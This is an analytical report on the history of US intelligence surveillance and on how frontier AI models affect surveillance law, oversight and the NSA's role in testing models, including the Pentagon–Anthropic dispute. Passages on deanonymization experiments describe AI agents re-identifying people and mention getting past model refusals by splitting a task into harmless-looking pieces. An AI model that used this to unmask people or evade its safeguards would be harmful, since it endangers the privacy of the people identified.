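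Senator Sam Ervin, the subcommittee's chairman, kept asking. In December 1970 a former sergeant, John O'Brien, wrote that his unit in Illinois had spied on about 800 people, including Senator Adlai Stevenson III. The secretary of the Army denied it after a three-day inquiry limited to questioning the unit's commander and its senior civilian. Two months later the Army admitted that it had a file on Stevenson. Ervin never got the generals he wanted as witnesses, but the Justice Department gave him a stack of documents more than four feet high. According to an analysis of these documents that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in 1972, most of the reports described peaceful, lawful activity and were of no practical use to commanders.

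The Army and the Defense Department ended the programme through their own directives, starting in 1970. Some of its targets sued, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because they had not shown a specific injury. Ervin's bill to make such spying a crime never became law.

### The FBI and the line between soldiers and civilians

The FBI's COINTELPRO did more harm to individuals than any of the military programmes. The name is short for "counterintelligence program", which the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) calls a misnomer for domestic covert action. The FBI began it in 1956 to disrupt the Communist Party, then extended it to the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black activists and the student left. By 1971 FBI headquarters had approved more than 2,000 actions.

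The FBI wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. It warned the leader of a Chicago gang that the Black Panthers were planning to kill him, hoping he would retaliate. Agents sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note he took as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

In March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover closed COINTELPRO the following month. One of the stolen papers carried the codename, and the television reporter Carl Stern later sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant.

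The FBI, which ran COINTELPRO, is a law-enforcement agency under the Justice Department, so the program is poor evidence that the military is especially dangerous. Civilian agencies also prompted much of the NSA's spying. The FBI alone supplied about 950 of the 1,200 American names on the civil disturbance list, and the Secret Service supplied most of the rest. The Internal Revenue Service kept intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups, and opened tax investigations for political reasons. The distinction between military and civilian agencies still mattered, because the NSA could intercept messages that the FBI could not reach, and the FBI could act on them inside the country. The critics' worry about a security lead is therefore reasonable if it extends to the civilian agencies that ask it for help.

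### What the reforms changed

The Senate and the House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Epsley-Jones and Frenzel's *The Church Committee Hearings & the FISA Court* traces that court to the 1975 hearings. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) credits the Church Committee with making illegal surveillance the exception instead of the routine. The public record for the two decades after 1978 mostly supports that.

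On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect international calls and emails without a court warrant if it believed that one party was linked to terrorism. The agency also collected records of Americans' calls in bulk. One lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, John Yoo, wrote the early opinions justifying this, and the White House refused to let the NSA's own lawyers read them. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies criticised this reliance on one lawyer.

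When Jack Goldsmith led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, he decided that part of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme had no adequate legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to approve the programme. President Bush renewed it without the department's signature, then changed it when Comey, the FBI's director and other officials prepared to resign. The public learned of the programme 21 months later, when *The New York Times* published a story that it had held back for about a year at the government's request.

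The 1978 reform made the NSA's programme illegal but did not stop it. The programme's exposure led Congress in 2008 to legalise much of what the agency had been doing, under looser supervision by the court, and to protect the phone companies from lawsuits. The telegraph companies had wanted the same protection in 1945.

In 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection of phone records under a law that let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued, in secret, that everyone's records were relevant because the terrorists' calls were somewhere among them. The NSA stored the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not their content, and analysts could search only from a number with a suspected link to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step further. The Privacy and Civil Liberties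 Oversight Board calculated in 2014 that if each person had called 75 new numbers, one search would reach about 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

The NSA also broke the court's rules. In 2009 it admitted that it had been checking each day's phone records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court concluded that one of the program's main safeguards had never worked effectively, and for several months he made the agency ask permission for each search. The court's oversight was real and came four years before Snowden's leak, but it left the bulk collection in place.

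After the leak, the oversight board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, which had to search them for the NSA on request. The NSA later gave up that smaller system, and the law authorizing it expired in 2020.

A review group that Barack Obama appointed in 2013 found no official attempt to suppress dissent in the later programmes. That year the NSA's inspector general told a senator that he knew of 12 cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems since 2003, several of them by employees who had looked up a partner. Other cases may have gone undetected. Even so, these abuses were very different from MINARET, in which senior officials approved the monitoring of protesters. The reforms seem to have protected political opponents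 much better than they limited the amount of data the NSA could collect.

### How purposes widened and how the public found out

Most of the programmes began in response to a foreign threat or an emergency and then spread. Tom Charles Huston, who coordinated a White House plan for more illegal spying in 1970, told the Church Committee that officials could move from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker. The committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let agencies gather political intelligence. Lyndon Johnson had the FBI check the names of people on his election opponent's staff.

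A former head of intelligence at the FBI testified that he had never heard anyone ask whether a planned operation was lawful. After 2001, officials did ask, but they kept the legal opinions secret. A secret opinion is better than none because a later lawyer, such as Goldsmith, can withdraw it. But secrecy also lets a weak argument stand for years, since nobody with a reason to challenge it can read it.

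| Programme | Began | Public learned | Years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Press reports and a Senate inquiry |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 15 | Burglary of an FBI office |
| Army surveillance | mid-1960s | 1970 | about 5 | Article by a former captain |
| MINARET, civil disturbance list | 1967 | 1975 | 8 | Senate inquiry |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Officials who talked to reporters |
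| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 | Leak by a contractor |

*USA Today* reported on the phone records in 2006, but the government did not confirm the programme until Snowden's leak. In most cases the first public disclosure came from a leak by an insider or a break-in, and official investigations followed. The Church Committee was created partly because of newspaper reports about the CIA. Defenders can fairly say that all six programmes came to light and ended or changed. Critics can reply that the public knows only about the programmes that came to light, and that finding them took between four and 30 years.

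The list is also a biased sample, because historians remember the programmes that went wrong, so it does not show how many intelligence programmes kept to their purpose. Some of the surveillance was useful. General Allen said the watch lists had helped prevent a major terrorist act in the United States, and the Church Committee credited FBI informants with uncovering plans to ambush police officers and to dynamite two city blocks. The committee wanted to set clear limits on domestic intelligence, not abolish it.

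### From collecting data to testing models

Testing a frontier model gives an agency access to software, but no new communications to read and no new power to collect them. To spy on Americans with the model, NSA staff would have to run it on data they already held or could gather under some other authority, and they could do the same with a model the agency had bought. So these cases are weak evidence that testing models leads to domestic spying, but stronger evidence of what can happen when companies grant access for a narrow purpose.

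SHAMROCK is the closest parallel among them. Telegraph companies handed over messages on the understanding that the government wanted only foreign ones, and they had no way to check. AI developers are in a better position in some ways. Anthropic sued the government over being blacklisted in 2026, while the telegraph companies kept quiet, and the access logs in the reported framework would help. But the government would keep those logs, and the telegraph companies had also objected at first, until the Army played them off against each other.

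Before the switch to magnetic tape, the NSA had too many telegrams to search them all for particular people. Afterwards a computer could do it, and a programme that had run for almost 20 years became a way to watch individual Americans. The government did not need to ask the companies for any new kind of access. An AI model that reads well could have a similar effect on data that agencies already hold, whether they obtained it through testing or through an ordinary purchase.

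The NSA's work on encryption standards is closer to AI model testing than any of the surveillance programmes are, because it involved giving technical judgments on products that the public would use. In the 1970s the agency advised on the Data Encryption Standard, and many outsiders suspected sabotage. It favoured a key short enough to worry critics, but researchers discovered around 1990 that the rest of the design resisted a powerful attack that had not been public when the standard came out.

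In a later and worse case, NIST, a civilian agency, published a standard in 2006 that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator designed by the NSA. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents from Snowden, reported in 2013, indicated that the NSA had deliberately planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator. NIST's role had not kept the NSA's spying mission from influencing the standard. The researchers could find the problem because NIST had published the design, but outsiders cannot examine the NSA's classified benchmark for AI models in the same way.

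## What frontier AI changes in the law of surveillance

U.S. security agencies hold a lot of information about Americans, much of it collected without a warrant. An email company may give them an American's message because a foreigner was on the other end. The NSA may pick up a call from an overseas cable, or an agency may buy records of a phone's movements from a data broker. A frontier model could let agencies read far more of this material, and several of the rules that protect Americans depend on staff being unable to read it all.

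### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008 after the exposure of the Bush-era wiretapping, lets agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court a certification that lists the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments. It also sets rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' messages and searching the collected communications. The court can approve the certification and its rules for up to a year, but it does not approve individual targets. NSA and FBI staff choose those by phone number or email address and write down their reasons for each one.

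The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 30% more than in 2023 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities*, 2026). By contrast, the court orders that require probable cause covered about 606 targets, 49 of them Americans.

When a foreign target writes to someone in Ohio, the NSA collects that message, a practice called incidental collection. The agency has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it gathers this way, according to Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Staff can search the collected messages for a particular American without a warrant. The FBI has done so millions of times, and the surveillance court found its violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". Agents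 had looked up political donors and people arrested during protests.

The rules have since become stricter. In 2024 Congress barred the FBI, with a few exceptions, from searching the database solely to find evidence of a crime. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The court also sometimes refuses requests. In February 2025 it rejected a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the stricter standard that the law sets for information about Americans. It approved the certification in April, after the government changed the rules.

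Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to run ODNI temporarily. Collection continues because the court reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the 2008 law lets existing approvals run until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). Companies must still hand over messages, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Sledge gives the final date as 17 March 2027.

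If Congress does not renew Section 702, the government will generally need a separate court order, with probable cause, for each target. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Himes and Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, is holding out for major reforms such as a warrant requirement. Congress had not settled the matter by late November.

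To fill the gap, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration in June to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance. Much of the NSA's foreign collection already rests on an executive order and gets far less outside supervision than collection under Section 702.

### Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, lets agencies collect communications overseas in bulk, without first choosing a target. For example, they can take all the calls into and out of a country, or everything that passes through a foreign data centre. In a programme codenamed SOMALGET, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

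No judge supervises this collection, and the agencies publish no yearly figures on it. Patel thinks they almost certainly collect far more under the order than under Section 702. Nobody outside the government can check that, but it is a reasonable guess because no list of targets limits the volume. The executive branch writes and enforces all the rules on Americans' information. An FBI agent needs little more than a "valid purpose" to search this data for information about an American.

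Both Section 702 and the executive order are meant for foreign intelligence, but officials can interpret that purpose broadly enough to cover people in the United States. The Trump administration has applied terrorism designations to alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and to Palestinian non-profits. Just Security warns that this could expose American organisations with even a slight connection to those groups to foreign intelligence investigations.

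### Purchased data

Agencies also buy commercially available information from brokers, who gather much of it from phone apps. Just Security cites press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The Defense Department admits it buys such data but has not disclosed how much.

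The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime usually requires a warrant. But from the 1970s, courts generally held that people lose this protection for records they leave with a bank, phone company or other third party. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception, ruling that police need a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a phone's location records.

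The Supreme Court widened the exception on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant for Google's location data on phones within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. A 6–3 majority held that acquiring the records was a search, even though they covered a short period. Google's service had logged each phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the unusual warrant was valid.

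Neither case involved a sale. Agencies argue that the warrant requirement applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, not when a broker sells them willingly. In *Chatrie*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which supports the agencies' argument. But she also wrote that the police conducted a search when they "gained access" to the data, which supports the other side because buyers also gain access.

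Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it makes little sense for the Fourth Amendment to depend on whether the government paid for the data. They accept that the Court did not address purchases and do not expect a ruling on them soon. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so it is hard to find one to challenge, and a case could then take years.

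Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has also argued that location data raises no Fourth Amendment concern when it is tied to a phone's advertising number instead of its phone number. This argument is weak because movements alone identify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found four places and times are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. The place where a phone is kept overnight often leads to a name.

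| Route | What agencies get | Who approves the collection | Warrant needed to search it for an American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Messages to and from chosen foreigners abroad | Surveillance court, once a year | No |
| Executive Order 12333 | Communications collected abroad, sometimes in bulk | Executive branch | No |
| Purchases | Locations, browsing history, app use | The agency that buys | No |

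### What the government counts as mass surveillance

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that contracts for AI models need no extra limits because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. They do bar it as the government defines it, but that definition excludes purchases of data, because nobody is compelled to hand the data over, and foreign intelligence programmes, because Americans are not their targets.

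An agency that wants to target an American's communications for foreign intelligence generally needs a court order based on probable cause. This requirement is a real obstacle to a new version of MINARET, the NSA's watch list of protesters, but a much weaker one to a general query of a database that already contains Americans' messages.

NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in the security agencies, adds little. Under it, their use of AI "must always be consistent with United States civil liberties" and with privacy law, which rules out unlawful surveillance. But the government considers all three routes lawful. Trump also rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum and framework, which limited national security uses of AI. Just Security describes those as a step forward that still left agencies too much discretion. The administration planned to issue a replacement framework in September.

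### The cost of reading

Suppose an agency takes in a million messages a day and an analyst can read 500, or about one a minute. Reading them all would take 2,000 analysts. If each costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, or about $600 per working day, the total is about $1.2 million a day.

Developers charge for AI by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. If each message takes 500 tokens, including the instructions and the model's brief assessment, processing a day's messages takes 500 million tokens. The table shows the cost at a range of assumed prices.

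| Price per million tokens | Cost of a day's reading | Share of the analysts' cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $50 | 0.004% |
| $1 | $500 | 0.04% |
| $10 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| $25 | $12,500 | 1% |

The model would remain cheaper than the analysts at any price below $2,400 per million tokens. At a million messages a day, it would also read the roughly 150,000 telegrams that SHAMROCK's analysts covered each month in under four hours.

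The saving is partly imaginary, because no agency would have hired 2,000 people to read everything. Analysts search for particular names, numbers or words and leave most messages unread. The model therefore mostly reads messages that nobody would have read, most of them to or from people of no intelligence interest.

A model makes mistakes, so people would still have to check its results. Suppose 100 of the million messages concern a real threat. If the model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, it flags about 10,090 in total, and fewer than one in 100 of those concerns a real threat. But 20 analysts could check them all in a day. The job used to need 2,000 people, so the number of people who could object to an improper search falls from 2,000 to 20.

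Errors like these matter less to an official who wants to intimidate critics than to one who wants to stop an attack. Just Security cites studies in which language models inferred people's political views from text that did not state them, and gives the hypothetical example of an analyst asking a model who is likely to take part in a protest against ICE. If the model names the wrong people, they may be visited by an officer or put on a watchlist, and the official may never learn of the mistake.

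Patel also worries that a model's statements cannot be traced to particular sources, although intelligence standards require this. That objection is stronger for predictions than for searches. An analyst can read an email that a model finds. But if a model predicts that someone will become violent and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or something prevented the violence.

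### Minimization rules written for human readers

Minimization rules limit how long agencies may keep what they collect about Americans and how they may share and search it. Patel argues that language models weaken three of these protections: the limit on retention, the masking of names and the logging of searches.

Agencies must normally delete information about Americans after five years. They can keep it longer if a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence need. Analysts had a reason to be selective because writing each justification took time, but a model could draft thousands a day. An official who had to approve 10,000 of them in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each. Analysts may also mark more material to keep, hoping that a later model will find something in it. This is a forecast, and Patel does not report an agency doing it.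 An agency could prevent it by limiting how many justifications an official may sign.

Masking protects Americans in the reports that agencies send each other by replacing their names with labels such as "USP1". A reader who wants a name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request and its decision. An AI model might work out the name from the rest of the report without a request or an obvious record.

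Patel's evidence for this comes from experiments in re-identification. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's comments, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for most of the rest. The process cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

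Lermen and colleagues then tried interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted for privacy before publishing. An earlier researcher, Li, had identified 6 of 24 scientists in this set. Lermen's team ran its agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and judged that it had named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. These results are less certain because there was no answer key, so the researchers had to check the matches by hand.

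In a larger test, researchers matched Hacker News accounts to a set of LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99% of the matches were right, language models found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method without them. On the harder task of linking Reddit accounts across film forums, language models found 2.8% at the same setting, compared with 0% for the older method.

The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people trying to hide. A masked intelligence report may also contain only a sentence or two about an American, much less than years of forum comments. But a reader at the FBI could combine the report with the bureau's own files, which the researchers' agent did not have. The experiments make Patel's worry plausible, but they don't show how often a model could unmask someone in a real report.

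An agency that ran the agent on 10,000 pseudonymous accounts would pay between $10,000 and $40,000. At the error rate in the Hacker News test, it would get about 740 wrong names, which could belong to innocent people.

The rule on searches is the easiest to get around with a model. Under Section 702, agencies must keep a record of every search term that identifies an American. NSA lawyers must approve such terms before analysts use them to search the contents of messages, and the Justice Department reviews every approval. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported 7,724 of these terms for 2025. But a language model searches by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model can find an American whose messages never use the word, without anyone typing in a name, number or address. The yearly count would not go up, even if the model had read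 every American's messages in the database to answer.

Such a question would still break the rules, because every Section 702 search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence and must avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily. But reviewers look for violations in the records of search terms, and the record of this search would not include an American's name. A question about foreign influence on a protest group would be harder to condemn, and the Army asked the NSA almost exactly that in 1967. Congress has not addressed how the search rules apply to AI, and any analysis by the surveillance court remains classified.

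These weaknesses depend partly on how the system is designed. A computer can record every question put to a model, every message the model opened and every answer it gave, far more than anyone can record about an analyst's reading. A model could also delete irrelevant messages from Americans before any person saw them. ODNI notes that searching for an American can protect that person, for example by showing that a traveller with a terrorist's name is someone else. For Section 702 data, the surveillance court could require records of a model's questions, reading and answers before approving the next certification. Nobody outside the executive branch has that power over data collected under Executive Order 12333 or bought from a broker.

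### What testing models adds

The NSA did not need a role in AI oversight to use language models on this data. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Getting a model a month early makes little difference to this work, since older models can already read and sort ordinary messages. If Congress moved the NSA's testing role to Commerce, the NSA would keep its data, legal powers and suppliers.

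Testers do gain expertise, but the June order covers hacking, and learning to get software exploits out of a model teaches them little about sorting email. A better hacking model could, however, help the NSA break into more foreign networks, where it can collect communications under Executive Order 12333 without court approval. Those networks also carry Americans' messages. There is no public report that the NSA has used Mythos to collect communications, but such hacking is the most direct way early access could increase the amount of Americans' data the agency holds.

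Access to models without safeguards could also matter. In the interview experiment, the agent refused or gave no answer for 22 of the 33 scientists. Lermen and colleagues do not separate refusals from failures to find anyone. Li had avoided refusals by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Refusals are therefore a minor obstacle to a determined researcher, but a tester with an unrestricted version would not encounter them.

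The access logs in the reported framework would make it harder to misuse a test model in this way. The rules on operational models matter more, because those models already run on the networks where agencies keep their data.

Officials who judge a model could also ask its developer to change what it refuses. For example, they might ask that it stop declining requests to profile people, and describe the change as a matter of reliability. Nobody has reported the NSA making such a demand. A large customer could ask for the same change, but the developer could lose that customer and still release its model on time. Commerce could make the same demand if it led the testing. It has no store of intercepted messages to search with the altered model, but the June order does not stop it from passing the model to an agency that has one.

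## When the overseer is also a major buyer

The Defense Department buys frontier models, and since June 2026 the director of the NSA, one of its agencies, has judged which models need review. Critics call this a conflict of interest because an official who must decide for the public also stands to gain from a particular decision. This can be true even if the official is honest and the gain isn't financial. For example, a model that hacks well makes the NSA's own work easier. Congress faced a similar problem in the 1970s with the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety.

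Officials who want a model might play down its dangers, hold back its release to keep an advantage over everyone else, or use their power over its release to get better contract terms from the developer. Playing down dangers leads to too many approvals and holding back releases leads to too few, so counting an agency's approvals would not be enough to detect the conflict.

### How wanting a model changes the judgment

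Suppose that approving a model would bring the public a benefit of 2, in arbitrary units, and an expected harm of 5 (for example, a 10% chance of a harm of 50). The model is also worth 4 to the overseeing agency's own missions. A neutral overseer gets 2 − 5 = −3 and refuses. An overseer that wants to use the model gets 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 and approves.

A good objection to this is that the agency's missions are supposed to serve the public. If the NSA uses the model to catch foreign hackers in a hospital's network, patients benefit. A neutral overseer should count that too, and would then also get 1 and approve. The conflict therefore lies in the agency counting its missions for more than they are worth to the public, not in counting them at all.

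Suppose the agency counts its missions at double their public value, while a neutral overseer counts them at exactly that value.

| Public value of the missions | Neutral overseer | Agency that counts them double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, refuses | 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, refuses |
| 2 | 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, refuses | 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, approves |
| 4 | 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, approves | 2 + 8 − 5 = 5, approves |

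The two disagree only when the missions' public value is between 1.5 and 3. Below that range even the biased agency refuses the model, and above it approving the model is the right decision. The doubling is an assumption, but some overweighting is likely. Officials see what a new tool does for their operations and build careers on it, while the harm from a hacking tool in the wrong hands falls on companies and hospitals they don't answer to. An overseer with no missions of its own can make the opposite mistake. If it gives the agency's missions no value, it refuses the model in the bottom row, even though the public would be better off with it.

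An agency may be able to use a model that has not been publicly released, as the NSA did with Mythos. Its desire to use a model is therefore likely to make it lenient mainly when it decides what its own staff may use, or when strictness might drive the developer away.

If the agency can use the model whether or not it is released, it may prefer that others wait. Suppose releasing a fairly safe model would bring the public a net benefit of 1. The agency estimates the harm to its missions at 1.5, because software makers would use the model to fix the flaws through which the agency enters foreign networks. It therefore holds the model back. If the agency gives its missions twice the weight they deserve, the real harm is 0.75, and the public would have been better off with the release.

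A buyer that also oversees a developer may have leverage without officials ever mentioning that they could delay its next model, because the developer weighs that risk itself. Suppose a contract is worth 2 to a company, but one of its terms would cost the company 3 in lost staff and customers. The company would lose 1 by accepting, so it turns the contract down. Now suppose the buyer could also delay the company's next model, which would cost the company 4. The company will accept if it thinks refusing carries more than a 25% chance of a delay, because the expected loss from refusing is then greater than 1.

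### Contracts and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon made deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google to develop military uses of their models, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Anthropic's deal was for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That ruling also sets out most of what the public knows about the company's later dispute with the department.

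Anthropic had built a version of its model, Claude Gov, for national security customers, with a looser usage policy than the commercial version. Agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and attack foreign networks, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and fire on targets without human input. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used the model. The department vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in place.

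On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. These terms let the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the developer. They are broad because the government considers it lawful to buy and search Americans' data without a warrant. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which had already excluded Anthropic, made deals with eight companies to use their models on classified networks.

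In NSPM-11, his June memorandum, Trump extended this policy to all the security agencies. He told them to make sure that no company could shut off a model they depended on, and to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The termination rule also applies to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The exceptions can cover testing arrangements, so an agency could keep testing a company's models after it had stopped buying them for other work.

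Two former officials read these terms differently in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA data scientist whose clearance Gabbard revoked in 2025, considers them a reasonable way for the government to manage its dependence on technology it cannot build. The government offers lucrative contracts, threatens to end them, and keeps several suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the country gains from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

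In the same memorandum, Trump gave the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The NSA's director therefore helps design the tests for AI that security agencies buy, while also judging which new models need review before release and running an agency that uses such models in its operations.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

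In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

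The surveillance dispute mainly concerned data that the government buys. Anthropic agreed to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but refused to let the department use them to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, according to a *New York Times* account cited in Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*. A court supervises collection under the Act, which includes Americans' intercepted messages, but no court supervises the commercial data. Senator Ron Wyden then wrote to Anthropic and three rivals to ask whether they stop government customers from using their products on such data.

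A second dispute concerned the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. He said this made him doubt that the software would keep working when troops needed it. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

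When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The California court later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

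Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Soon afterwards Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within a week, civilian bodies including the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance regulator began to stop using Claude.

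The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who had led the negotiations, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March that gave the government's whole rationale for the designation. He wrote that the risk had risen "when Anthropic insisted on terms of service" that went beyond the law, and again when the company took its case to the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

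The memo is the best available evidence that a buyer's interests can affect its judgment of risk. The official who negotiated the contract also assessed the danger, and he listed the company's bargaining position as one reason he considered the company dangerous. Department rules required a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, to assess the risk. The government later conceded that it had made procedural errors.

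### OpenAI's version of the same limits

Hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It included bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons, which sounded much like the limits Anthropic had just lost its contracts over. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked why the department had accepted these limits from one company and not the other.

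The wording of OpenAI's contract may be part of the answer. It bars "deliberate" surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, but agencies that buy bulk data for foreign intelligence treat the Americans in it as incidental. Laperruque's example is the Muslim prayer app whose location data the military bought. If only 1% of its 98 million users were Americans, the purchase would have covered nearly a million of them, arguably without any deliberate surveillance.

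The government has also long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching it afterwards. Under that definition, the military could use OpenAI's tools to sort through records of Americans' movements in a database it already owned. Laperruque says only that the contract's published terms leave open whether this is allowed.

OpenAI also excluded the NSA and other military intelligence agencies from the agreement. This is a limit, though nothing published shows whether those agencies could ask another part of the department to run a task for them. The department may have treated OpenAI more leniently because it favoured the company as a supplier, as the critics' premise predicts, but it may also have accepted OpenAI's terms because they restricted the department less.

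### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws against it. One, passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before District Judge Rita Lin in California. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

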